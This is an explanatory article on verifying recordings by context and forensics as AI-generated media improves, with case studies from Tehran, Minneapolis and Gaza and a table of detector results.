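# Verifying recordings by context when synthetic media cannot be told from real

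## What it takes to verify a recording

Verifying a recording means finding out whether a photograph, video or audio clip is what its uploader or publisher presents it as. Journalists do this before they run footage from a stranger, and human rights researchers do it before they use a clip to accuse an army. A party that offers a recording in court must do a version of this that lawyers call authentication, which means showing that the recording is what the party says it is.

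For years, part of verifying a recording was looking for flaws, such as a hand with too many fingers or a statistical pattern that no camera produces. Image, video and audio generators now leave fewer of these flaws, so anyone who has to rely on a recording needs another way to tell that a file is fake when nothing inside it shows this.

### Event, footage and caption

A clip that spreads online usually comes with three claims. The event claim is that something happened, such as a missile hitting an apartment building. The footage claim is that a camera recorded these images as the event happened. The caption claim is that the description correctly identifies the date, the place, the people and the culprit.

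If the footage claim is true, the event claim is too, since a camera cannot record a strike that never took place. But the event claim can be true even if the footage is fake. Israel did strike Evin prison in Tehran, but a video of the strike that major newsrooms validated was fabricated, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. Its three authors work at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses.

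A second Iranian case remains unresolved. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated what looked like a recording of a CCTV screen. It showed a strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran, that hit a six-storey building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. The strike and the civilian casualties are well documented. Fact-checkers and some forensic experts declared the video genuine after matching its buildings to the real street and comparing it with other footage. One investigator also worked out the coordinates of two separate strikes. But AI-detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted found patches of blurring that could come from in-painting (having a model redraw part of a frame), and they thought the blast moved the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally.

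Both groups could be right, because someone who redraws a few figures in a real CCTV recording leaves the street unchanged, so the location would still match. The result would be a hybrid image, a real photograph or video in which AI has changed a small but important part. Filming a screen can also add blur, which makes the blurred patches weaker evidence than they would be in an original file.

A caption can be wrong even when the recording is real. During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles, the *San Francisco Chronicle* published authentic photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor. The chatbot Grok wrongly attributed them to the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, would have revealed the error.

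A fake video of a real strike can still mislead, because people rarely use a video only to show that a strike occurred. They use it to count the dead, identify the weapon or establish who was standing in the road, and the clip may be the only source on those points. The WITNESS paper describes the danger as greatest when a trusted organisation verifies a clip that introduces claims nobody else has confirmed.

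### Artifacts and context

An artifact is a flaw or statistical trace in a file that shows that someone generated or edited it. *Detecting AI-Generated Video* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 221 works and sorts these traces by where a detector looks for them. Some appear in single frames, such as irregular geometry or an odd distribution of fine detail. Others appear only across frames, such as an object changing shape or motion that lacks the continuity of a physical scene. When a face is talking, the lips may not match the sounds, or the skin may lack the faint colour changes that a pulse causes.

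Each trace can be detected only under certain conditions. Later processing of a file can erase frame-level traces, and pulse detection needs a high frame rate and an unobstructed face, which a phone video of a bombing rarely provides. Detection also depends on how the video was forged. Hou and colleagues note that a local edit keeps an authentic recording as its base and so tends to leave traces concentrated around the change. A fully generated video has no edited region where such traces would concentrate.

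Contextual verification tests a recording against facts outside the file: its source, its date and place, its history online, and other evidence of the same event. Open-source investigators do much of this work, using public material such as social media posts, maps and satellite images. Their field is often called OSINT. Their two best-known techniques are geolocation and chronolocation. Geolocation is working out where a recording was made by matching what it shows to maps and other images. Chronolocation is working out when it was made, using shadows, weather, dated changes to a street and posting times.

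A test image from WITNESS shows how a fact from outside a recording can expose it as fake. The researchers took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, which had burned in July 2025, used an image model to restore the building, and added a CCTV timestamp of 10:45 on the morning of 15 October 2025. The version of Google's Gemini chatbot they tested described the shadows and street activity as consistent with the stamped time. Its answers mentioned the fire only when the researchers asked whether the picture showed the building as it now looked. Anyone who knew that the building had burned down three months before the stamped date could reject the image without studying its pixels.

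Hou and colleagues want detection research to move in this direction too. They propose replacing the question "did AI make this?" with a test of factual fidelity, meaning whether what a video depicts agrees with the real world at the time and place it implies. That test would catch the Kut picture. It would be less effective against a careful fabrication of a strike that did happen, because the main facts in such a video are correct. Factual fidelity tests the event and the caption, and the footage claim can be false even when both are true.

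### Four meanings of "indistinguishable"

People often say that synthetic media has become indistinguishable from real media without saying to whom.

In the weakest sense, synthetic media passes for real with an ordinary viewer who sees a clip once on a small screen and isn't looking for tricks. Even professionals no longer find that polish separates synthetic images from photographs. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a test by the image company Everypixel in which 13 production professionals ranked pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 above photographs overall, though the model had no statistically clear advantage head to head. They were judging how well the images served commercial work, not whether they were real.

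Experts are harder to satisfy because they can stop the video, enlarge it, measure a shadow and ask for the original file. They may also know what a blast does to a parked motorcycle. Detection software can pick up statistical patterns that people can't see, but heavy compression or noise can hide the traces it depends on. Both experts and software make mistakes, and a file may fool one but not the other.

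In the strongest sense, synthetic media cannot be told from real when no possible test of the file could do better than guessing. If an analyst receives real and generated files in equal numbers, the best accuracy any test can reach is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two probability distributions. This distance is 0 when every file is equally likely to come from either source and 1 when the distributions never overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore 55 percent at *d* = 0.1 and 50 percent, the same as guessing, at *d* = 0.

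The limit on detection applies only to what is in the file. A generator could match the statistics of camera footage perfectly and still show an intact shopping centre at a site where the real one is in ruins.

### What generators can do in late 2026

OpenAI released its newest image model on 4 November, with faster generation and more precise editing. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the previous version, released in September, which produced more natural lighting and better preserved the subjects of reference photographs. For hybrid images, the better preservation may matter more than the lighting, because a forger who alters one detail needs everything else to stay the same. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, which is newer still, entered the rankings of Arena,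 a site where users vote blind between outputs, in the last week of November. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists it eleventh among image models. Arena's votes measure which images users prefer, and a preferred image may still not pass for a photograph.

Video generation has also improved quickly. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai launched in late November, produces up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue and sound effects in one pass. It tied for first place on a leading ranking of models that animate a still image, according to Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026). Reviewers at 爱范儿 gave it one screenshot from a video game and got back an unbroken 30-second car chase with almost no serious errors (*Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2*, 2026). At the list price of 0.5 yuan a second, that clip costs 15 yuan, or about two US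 dollars. Sand.ai also plans to release the model's weights, which would let anyone with the hardware run it outside the company's control.

The other current leaders include Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview. None is flawless. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, from mid-November, reports complaints from daily users of such models that a character's face changes between shots, Chinese shop signs come out as gibberish, and noodles twist impossibly around chopsticks. Because of flaws like these, today's video is not "indistinguishable" in the strongest sense. But they are easier to avoid in a single grainy shot from a fixed camera, and much conflict footage takes that form.

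The value of geolocation depends a good deal on whether a generator can reproduce a real, identifiable place. WITNESS thought that video models generally could not do this well enough to survive rigorous scrutiny, but expected the limitation to be short-lived. It was writing about models of the Veo 3 and Sora 2 generation. Sora 2 was discontinued on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

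Google has since connected its generators to its maps. In April 2026 it announced a tool that creates images of actual American locations from Street View photographs, and its video model Veo can then animate the images (Google, 2026, *Three new ways to build with real-world imagery and AI*). Google offered the tool to film studios and advertisers in a private preview. A month later it extended the idea to simulated places that a user can move through (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). Early results still had soft textures and other visible defects, according to The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View*. Google has since replaced the underlying model with a newer one, which it opened to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The widest release came in July,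 when Google let anyone using Google Earth on the web zoom in on a spot, type a request and receive a photorealistic picture set in that landscape (Horowitz, 2026, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*).

Almost anyone can now make a plausible still image of a real place. A video that matches the street when an investigator compares them window by window is harder to make, and none of these announcements demonstrates one. But a forger may not need to generate the street from scratch, because animating or altering a genuine photograph of it gets most of the geography right.

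### Weighing evidence with odds

Few checks prove a recording real or fake. Most shift the probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

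Suppose an investigator thinks one in five clips from a certain kind of anonymous account records what its caption describes. The prior odds that such a clip is genuine are 1 to 4. The investigator then matches the buildings in one clip to a real street. Say 80 percent of genuine clips would allow such a match, and only 4 percent of fakes. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20, so the posterior odds are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. The match has raised the probability that the clip is genuine from 20 percent to about 83 percent.

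If generators improve until 40 percent of fakes match a real street that closely, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the posterior odds to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. The investigator has done the same work with the same skill but learned much less from it. The figures are invented, but they show how better generators weaken a contextual check without any noticeable change in the check itself. In the extreme case, where no test can tell a fake file from a real one, every examination of the file's contents has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

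The rule also helps separate the question of whether the event happened from whether the footage is authentic. Hospital records and neighbours' accounts can make it almost certain that the strike on Borhan Street happened. But they barely change the odds that the video is authentic if the likely forger is someone embellishing a real strike, because that forger would have chosen a strike with such evidence.

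### Where trust could rest, and who needs it

There are four main views on what to rely on as artifacts disappear. The first is that context was always the main test, so investigators lose a convenience but keep their main method. Defenders of forensic analysis reply that files, especially edited ones, still contain usable traces, and that context alone will miss a small change to a real recording. Others would secure recordings from the start through signed capture, in which a camera or app attaches a cryptographic signature as it records, and a chain of custody, which documents everyone who held the recording and what they did to it. The fourth view is to trust witnesses and institutions, since a witness can answer questions and a newspaper has a reputation to lose.

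Which of these is most useful depends partly on who is asking. An open-source investigator often has weeks, can publish a finding with its doubts attached, and can leave a question open. In return, the investigator should use a method that others can repeat and show every step and source. A newsroom on deadline has hours, many incoming clips and a small staff, but it can also report the event from other evidence and leave the clip out, an option people tend to forget. A court needs someone to answer for the item. According to the Reuters Institute article, courts usually rely on testimony from human investigators, who must explain their part in collecting and analysing the material. The legal threshold varies between courts, but an opponent can normally challenge the testimony.

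On Borhan Street, an investigator could map both strikes and mark the video as unresolved, and an editor could report the deaths without showing the video. A court that had to decide whether a particular man was crossing the road when the bomb fell might have only the video as evidence, and would then have to settle the footage claim.

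## The case that context was always the main test

Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts and crimes mostly from public material, in 2014. In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel struck Iran and false war footage flooded social media, he said that despite better fakes, the group's methods "still hold because we focus on provenance and context, not just pixels" (Weatherbed, *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes*, 2026). Provenance is the account of where an item came from and how it reached its present holder. Higgins conceded that investigators had far more noise to search through, and that people caught on real footage could now more easily claim it was fake.

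His view makes sense because much false footage has been real footage with a false caption. Weatherbed describes a Facebook video that supposedly showed missiles hitting an Israeli nuclear facility but actually showed an ammunition depot exploding in Ukraine in 2017. Nobody had altered the images, so there was no artifact to find. The only way to catch the error was to look outside the file, as investigators were doing long before generators were any good.

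But the same history gives a reason for doubt. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) recommends its methods especially for checking that a video of breaking news isn't an old one. An old clip has an earlier copy somewhere and shows a different place or date from the one claimed, while a newly generated clip has no such copy and can be made to match its caption. Methods that have worked against recycled footage therefore may not work as well against fabricated footage, and some steps carry over much better than others.

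### The first copy and the original file

Investigators who find a newsworthy clip save it at once, because posts disappear. They then check whether it has appeared before by running a reverse image search on the picture, or on a still from the video, through Google, Yandex, TinEye or a similar service. One earlier match can end the inquiry, since a clip posted in 2017 can't show a strike in 2026.

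An empty result means much less. The verification team at ABC News warns that searches on breaking news footage almost always find nothing, and that this doesn't mean a picture is new or real. Suppose a search comes back empty for 98 percent of genuine new clips, 70 percent of recycled clips and 99 percent of newly generated ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The empty result favours "genuine" over "recycled" by a likelihood ratio of 98 to 70, or 1.4. Between "genuine" and "generated" the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the search barely helps the investigator tell them apart.

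Older posts from the account that shared the earliest copy can show whether its owner lives in the city in question or has passed off dubious clips before. Jeremy Carrasco, the creator of ShowtoolsAI, told Weatherbed to look at the account's age as well. Convincing generators are recent, so the accounts that push their output are often new, or have no older posts. This is only a weak sign, because a bystander may open an account just to share what she filmed.

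The investigator then asks the uploader for the original file. Social platforms compress video and strip out its metadata, the camera's record of when, and sometimes where, it was shot. Screen recordings lose quality and metadata too, as the journalism institute Poynter (2026) notes in its advice to newsrooms. Bellingcat reads metadata with a free program called ExifTool. ExifTool can also rewrite metadata, so a matching date is useful evidence but not proof. Even so, Bellingcat warns in its guide that some videos may be nearly impossible to verify without the original.

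### Matching the place

Practitioners rely on geolocation more than on any other step. Willis, a forensic journalist, called it "the bread and butter" of verification in a 2022 *Washington Post* article and said her team would never publish a clip it had not located. FlowingData's *Visual forensics to spot fake videos and photos* (2022) quotes the passage.

Investigators start with whatever narrows the search, such as a shop sign, a licence plate or the outline of a hill. When a clip shows only a church near a bridge and a petrol station, they can use a Bellingcat tool that searches OpenStreetMap for that combination. AI models can now also suggest possible locations, though a person still has to confirm them. Investigators then compare the clip with satellite images and street-level photographs, checking road markings, utility poles and the spacing of windows.

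A good match also shows where the camera was. If a lamp post lines up in the frame with the corner of a building behind it, the camera was somewhere on the line through both on the map. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. This can expose a false story about who filmed the clip, for instance if the lines cross inside a locked building or in the middle of a river.

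Geolocation exposes almost all recycled footage, because footage from another city won't match the claimed location. It also exposes generated clips of streets that don't exist. But it misses fakes based on a photograph of the right street and real recordings altered in one small part.

### Bracketing the date

To date a recording, an investigator looks for two limits. Something in the picture sets the earliest possible date, and the first known posting sets the latest.

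A hypothetical clip shows a burnt-out kiosk. A reliably dated photograph shows the kiosk undamaged on 3 May, so the clip was recorded after that. The earliest known post of the clip is from 9 May, so it existed by then. A caption dating the clip to 11 May is therefore false, though 6 May could be true. If the road in the clip is wet and it rained only on 5 May between those dates, the clip was probably recorded that day.

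The later limit is the stronger of the two, because nobody can post a file before it exists. The first known posting may not be the first, but finding an earlier copy would only make that limit earlier. An investigator must convert every posting time to the same time zone, since an error of a few hours can make a clip seem to appear before the event it shows. The earlier limit depends on more assumptions, namely that someone dated the comparison photograph correctly and that the kiosk had not burned before.

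Content can also move the latest possible date earlier. A genuine picture that shows a building intact must have been taken before the building burned down. The altered image of the shopping centre in Kut failed on this point.

If a clip is fabricated, the bracket shows when the forger made it, not when an event happened. If someone made the kiosk video on 8 May from photographs of the burnt kiosk, the investigator would still date the clip to between 3 and 9 May, and would be right about the file. So a bracket can prove a caption wrong, but a caption that fits the bracket may still describe a fabricated clip.

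### Reading the sun

Shadows can give a time of day and sometimes a date. Suppose a video from Tehran shows a vertical post 2 metres high that casts a shadow 2 metres long on level ground. The sun's altitude *h*, its angle above the horizon, follows from

tan *h* = height of post / length of shadow = 2 / 2 = 1

so *h* is 45 degrees. By itself this doesn't narrow things much. In Tehran the sun reaches 45 degrees on every day from about 25 February to 17 October, usually once in the morning and once in the afternoon.

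The direction of the shadow supplies what is missing. Say that the map shows the shadow pointing north-west. The sun is then in the south-east, at a compass bearing *A* of 135 degrees. Tehran's latitude *φ* is about 35.7 degrees north. These three numbers give the sun's declination *δ*, which is how far north or south of the equator the sun stands overhead:

sin *δ* = sin *φ* sin *h* + cos *φ* cos *h* cos *A*

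Putting in the figures makes the right-hand side 0.413 − 0.406, or about 0.007, so the declination is about 0.4 degrees north. The sun's declination climbs from 23.4 degrees south in December to 23.4 degrees north in June and then falls back, so it passes through most values twice a year. It is 0.4 degrees north on about 21 March and again on about 22 September.

The time comes from the hour angle *H*, which measures how far the Earth still has to turn before the sun is at its highest:

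sin *H* = −sin *A* cos *h* / cos *δ*

This gives −30 degrees. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the recording was made two hours before solar noon. In Tehran, solar noon comes at about 12:12 clock time in late March and 11:57 in late September, which puts the recording at about 10:12 or 9:57. SunCalc, a free website, does all of these calculations for you.

To choose between March and September, the investigator checks which month falls within the bracket of possible dates. If someone posted the clip in April and it shows a shop that opened in January, only March fits.

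A small measurement error, such as reading the shadow as 2.1 metres instead of 2, moves the March date by about three days. Near midsummer, when the sun's path barely changes from day to day, the same error could move the date by several weeks. Shadows are therefore more useful for checking a claimed time on a known date than for finding an unknown date. They also offer little protection against a careful forger, who can alter one detail of a real recording and leave its shadows intact, or use SunCalc to find a believable time for a caption.

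### Lining up recordings and showing the work

When several people film the same event, an investigator can place their recordings on one timeline. Gunshots help because each one makes a sharp spike in the sound wave. According to Poynter, Amanda Anderson, a video journalist at *The Minnesota Star Tribune*, used those spikes to line up bystander clips of shootings by federal officers in Minneapolis in January 2026.

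When the gaps between shots are uneven, only one alignment makes all the spikes in two clips coincide. If ten shots came at even intervals, an editor could slide one clip along by a whole shot and nine of the ten spikes would still coincide. The editor also has to correct for the time sound takes to reach each phone. Sound travels at roughly 320 metres a second in cold winter air, so a phone 32 metres farther from the gun records each shot a tenth of a second later. At 30 frames a second that is three frames, enough to confuse the order of two quick movements. Once geolocation has shown where each phone was, the delay is easy to calculate.

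A shared timeline also shows gaps in the footage. The *Star Tribune* team wanted to report that the officer who shot Renee Good, a woman killed in Minneapolis earlier that month, had left the scene. They could recognise his haircut in several videos but lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they didn't report it.

The last step is to publish how the recording was checked, including the coordinates, the matched stills and links to saved copies of the posts. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at *The New York Times*, told the Reuters Institute that his team tries to "show and not tell", partly because openness brings in people who know more. Publishing the steps also lets others repeat the work. The WITNESS researchers, writing for the Reuters Institute, object to using a chatbot as a verifier partly because this is hard to do when its answer can change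 with the wording or language of the question.

### The shooting of Alex Pretti

On 24 January 2026 federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis during an immigration operation. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached agents with a 9 mm semi-automatic handgun and resisted when they tried to disarm him. Kristi Noem, the department's secretary, said he had come "to inflict maximum damage and kill law enforcement" (The Daily Beast, *Multiple Videos Undercut DHS Account of VA Nurse's Killing in Minneapolis*, 2026).

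At least five bystanders filmed the encounter in which Alex Pretti was killed on their phones. Vinick, Looft and colleagues (2026) built ABC News's *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* from five videos the network had verified. Reuters' *The Beating and Repeated Shooting of Alex Pretti* (2026) confirmed the place and date of its footage from the metadata of original files.

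Bellingcat put the available footage on a single synchronised timeline and began posting findings the same day. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Higgins says Bellingcat expected the government to put out false information, so it published each finding once it had verified it rather than waiting a day for a full article. He says the synchronised video spread almost like a meme and also informed the journalists who were questioning the White House.

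The footage shows that before the struggle, Pretti has a phone in his right hand and his left hand up, palm out. He backs away while an agent pushes him, and agents then wrestle him down. According to Raw Story's *Victim disarmed 'before first shot was fired' in latest agent-involved killing*, Bellingcat found that one of the agents took his gun before anyone fired, and it wrote that its findings "clearly contradict the DHS narrative".

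Human Rights Watch's *US Second Unjustified Killing by Federal Agents in Minneapolis* (2026) describes the next moments in sequence. As one agent carries Pretti's gun away, another draws his weapon and moves behind him. When a shot sounds, he is the only agent in view with a drawn gun. Three more shots follow quickly, and the slide of his handgun visibly moves back.

Robert Maher, an audio forensics expert at Montana State University, measured a pause of just under a second after those four shots, according to a report from the Californian station KION. Pretti is lying face up and motionless. A second agent draws his weapon, and a fifth shot is heard. Five more shots follow after another pause, for a total of ten. ABC News's own audio analysis found the same number, and ABC timed the whole sequence at under five seconds.

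Bellingcat had concluded from the videos that two agents fired. Within days, the government's own internal review reported that a Border Patrol agent had fired a Glock 19 and a customs officer a Glock 47, according to OPB's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death* (2026). This is a strong check on the method because the review came from the side with the least interest in confirming Bellingcat's work.

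The synchronised footage contradicted the official account by showing that Pretti was holding a phone when he met the agents, and that they had his gun before they shot him. Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump officials' statements about Alex Pretti's fatal shooting by Border Patrol agents*, also found that the government had offered no evidence for its early statements that he attacked officers. Pretti did own and carry a gun. According to the internal review, he resisted, and an agent shouted several times that he had a gun, about five seconds before the first shot. The footage could not show whether the agents who fired knew that a colleague had already taken it.

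This verification did not rely on finding artifacts. A forger would have had to produce five views that agreed on every shot and movement, then get five apparently unconnected people to post them within hours. Such agreement proves less if the sources are not really independent, but here it was strong evidence.

A photograph from the same case was harder to verify because it came from a party to the dispute and there was no second angle to compare it with. When the government released the picture of the gun it said it had recovered from Pretti, journalists at the *Star Tribune* immediately wondered whether it was real. The federal government had already circulated an AI-altered photograph of a woman's arrest in which she appeared to be crying.

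### What went wrong at Al-Ahli

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Early reports put the death toll in the hundreds, and several newsrooms, including *The New York Times* and CNN, cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Visual investigators at major newsrooms and independent groups then analyzed the footage. According to Columbia Journalism Review, some of their findings contradicted one another, several contained errors or were inconclusive, and corrections and editors' notes followed.

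This is a serious problem for anyone who says that context is enough. These skilled teams used the standard method on much the same material and reached different answers. If that can happen when the footage is real, it is hard to see why people should trust the method when some of the footage may be synthetic.

Browne calls the episode "disappointing" for this reason. He says his own team was fairly confident in its analysis from early on and put it through repeated editorial checks. He gives two explanations for what went wrong more widely. First, the work needed specialists and original files. Copies often have a different frame rate, and an investigator working from a copy can miss a detonation. Second, good graphics and open-source material don't replace reporting, and a newsroom has to get both right.

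Changing a video's frame rate can remove details and distort timing. A phone that films at 60 frames a second takes a picture every 17 milliseconds. If a platform converts the video to 30 frames a second by dropping every other frame, a flash that appears in only one frame has an even chance of being lost. Timing matters when an investigator counts the frames between a flash and its bang to work out how far away an explosion was. A count of 100 frames means a gap of 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, but 4 seconds at 25. With sound travelling at 340 metres a second, using the wrong frame rate changes the estimated distance by more than 200 metres. Two careful teams with different copies of the same video could easily disagree by that much.

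Browne's reply explains part of the failure. Missing frames can account for a missed flash, but original files don't settle what a light in the sky was or who launched it. The bystander videos showed fire, wrecked cars and a crater, but not who was responsible. Browne describes investigations as asking whether something happened, then what exactly happened, and then who did it. At Al-Ahli it was easy to establish that something had happened but very hard to establish who did it, whereas the Minneapolis footage showed the people who fired.

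The Al-Ahli case is therefore better evidence about the limits of open-source investigation than about fakes. An artifact detector would not have helped, because people would still have disagreed about who was responsible even if it had found every clip authentic. A newsroom that has confirmed a recording's place and time still needs separate evidence before naming who was to blame.

### When there is less to compare

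Checking context also depends on having other material for comparison, and in some wars there is now much less of it. Alison Killing, who works on visual investigations at the *Financial Times*, told Columbia Journalism Review that Syria and Ukraine had produced a huge volume of footage, but that the amount dropped dramatically in Iran and Gaza. She thinks this is partly because people who want to commit abuses have learned what open-source investigators can do with video. A lone clip can still pass geolocation and a shadow check, but investigators cannot compare it with footage from a second camera.

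The satellite images used to check recordings are also becoming harder to get and to trust. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East. Krishna Karra, a remote sensing journalist at Bloomberg News, says many of the images the Chinese company MizarVision published during the Iran conflict were AI-upscaled or recoloured versions of another firm's pictures. In July Google added its image generator to Google Earth, which let users make fake satellite images, but it quickly reversed the change after journalists and others objected. Investigators who match a suspect clip to a satellite picture now have to check where that picture came from.

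Karra's answer is to treat satellite images as a long series of data and look for changes across many dates, because a long series is harder to fake than a single before-and-after pair. Others rely more on people. Robert Trafford of the research agency Forensic Architecture says most of the material in its recent Gaza work came through semi-closed channels such as Telegram groups, where access often depended on members already trusting the investigators. This is still context, but an outsider can't repeat it as easily as a Google Maps search.

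Newsrooms that rely on context still examine the picture as well. When images of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro spread after US forces seized him in January 2026, the *Times* noticed that an aircraft had strange windows, that the pictures came from unknown sources, and that his clothing differed between two of them. None of these details proved that the images were fake, but together they were enough for the paper to reject them, Weatherbed reports. The *Times* did print one image of Maduro in custody that President Trump had posted, though it could not authenticate it. The paper ran a screenshot of the whole post to present it as a statement by the president rather than a news photograph.

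Henk van Ess, who trains investigators and builds verification tools, thinks that old-fashioned detective work and detection software will each probably fail without the other. The hardest case he describes to Columbia Journalism Review is an atrocity photograph that is 99 percent real, in which someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. The street matches the map, the shadows fit the time of day and the date falls within the possible range. Unless another picture of the same soldier turns up, the only evidence of the change may be in the file itself.

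## The case for keeping forensic analysis

If someone changes a badge in a real photograph, a geolocation match is as likely for the altered version as for the original. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the badge was changed, even though the badge may determine which army is accused.

Van Ess, in *The Hydra Problem* (2026), calls such a change a "surgical edit". His example is a photograph of four missiles taking off, released by Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2008. The missile test was real, but the original photograph showed only three missiles taking off because one had failed. Someone had made the fourth by copying smoke trails from the others. Newspapers around the world put the picture on their front pages before bloggers spotted the copying.

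Knowing the source doesn't rule out such an edit either. In March 2024 Kensington Palace released a Mother's Day photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children. Nobody doubted who had issued it or who was in it, but the picture had been altered, and the Associated Press withdrew it hours later, as Putterman recounts in *Princess Kate's altered photo* (2024).

### Finding a small change in a large picture

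Van Ess describes an edit of 50 by 50 pixels in a picture of 4,000 by 3,000, about 0.02 percent of the image. Suppose a detector rates each patch from 0 to 1 for signs of AI and reports the average. If untouched patches score 0.05 and the edited badge scores 1, the badge raises the average from 0.0500 to 0.0502, which nobody would notice. Van Ess's remedy is software that finds the most suspicious region and reports on only that region.

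But searching for the worst patch raises the risk of a false flag, because the picture contains 4,800 patches of that size. If the test wrongly flags one clean patch in 1,000, and the errors are independent, an untouched picture has a 99 percent chance of at least one false flag. An investigator who decides beforehand that only the badge matters tests one patch, so the risk stays at one in 1,000.

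The error rate is invented, but the example supports van Ess's view that a detector and a detective are each likely to fail alone. The detective knows the case depends on the badge but can't see the edit. The detector may flag the edit, but its output doesn't show which of several flags matters.

Van Ess has a commercial interest, since he runs a detection service called Image Whisperer, but he has also published its failures. According to Image Whisperer's *Why AI Detection Fails on the Fakes That Matter Most*, a software engineer pasted himself in front of the Eiffel Tower, and the service rated the result "likely authentic" because it was checking for a fully synthetic image. A journalist at the news agency AFP then submitted a fake picture of the Canadian politician Justin Trudeau. Three models put the probability that it was AI-generated at 69, 94 and 99 percent. The service relied on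 the lowest score and returned "inconclusive", although melted faces were plainly visible in the crowd.

Van Ess has since separated two questions that the service used to mix: whether AI made the whole image, and whether someone edited part of a real one. The correct answers for the badge photograph are no to the first and yes to the second, which the old display would have presented as a contradiction.

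### What a file can still show

The pixels of a camera sensor don't all respond equally to the same light. The differences are tiny, but they stay the same from picture to picture, so they work as a fingerprint. Roughly,

recorded image = scene × (1 + *K*) + random noise

where *K* is the sensor's fixed pattern. An analyst estimates *K* by removing the scene from many pictures taken with one camera and averaging what remains, which cancels most of the random noise. In a composite from two cameras the pattern changes at the join. Where a model has redrawn part of a photograph, the pattern should be missing.

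Better generators don't restore this fingerprint by themselves, because it belongs to one physical camera. But resizing and recompression weaken it, and small edits are hard to test because they cover few pixels. Over 2,500 pixels, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√2500, or 0.02, which can be as large as the real signal in a compressed picture.

JPEG compression leaves traces of its own because it works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail each time someone saves the file. A badge pasted in from another picture has a different compression history from the uniform around it. ShadowDragon's *How to use the image forensics tool* explains that error level analysis looks for such differences by resaving the picture at a known quality and subtracting the result from the original. The areas that changed most appear brightest in the output. When a platform recompresses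 the entire picture, it overwrites much of this history.

Some editing models redraw the whole frame to change one detail. This can leave no boundary around that detail for a compression test to find, but it also damages the camera's sensor pattern across the whole image. An analyst who has other pictures from the same camera may therefore still detect the edit.

Geometry and lighting cues survive compression better than pixel-level traces do. If a scene has one light source, lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points of their shadows must all meet at one place in the picture or run parallel. Saving the file again doesn't move those lines. But generators are getting better at such scenes, and the test doesn't help with a flat object such as a badge, which casts no useful shadow.

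Visible defects in synthetic media disappear fastest. In his guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, van Ess writes that the misaligned ears and painted-on teeth of early 2023 have become rare. He worries that a journalist who learned to look for them may now confidently accept an obvious fake as real. Traces in an image's frequency spectrum last longer, but only software can measure them, and van Ess rates this method as strongest against older kinds of generator.

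Watermark detection works even if the generator makes no mistakes. SynthID, which Google developed, embeds an invisible pattern in an image as a model creates or edits it, and a matching detector reads the pattern. In January 2026 European broadcasters' investigators used it to expose a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro's capture hours before the White House released a real one, according to EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*. In May OpenAI added SynthID to its own generators, and Google built the check into its search tools and Chrome browser, Indicator reported. The watermark can survive some editing, but heavy filters or photographing the image on a screen may make it unreadable.

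### How often tools and people are right

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports one of the most useful recent tests, which covered hybrid images. The three researchers work at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from news organisations and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two altered versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the picture's meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship. They then ran all 45 images through five detectors and counted any score of 50 percent or more as a verdict of AI.

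| Detector | Untouched, called AI | Lightly edited, called AI | Meaning changed, called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

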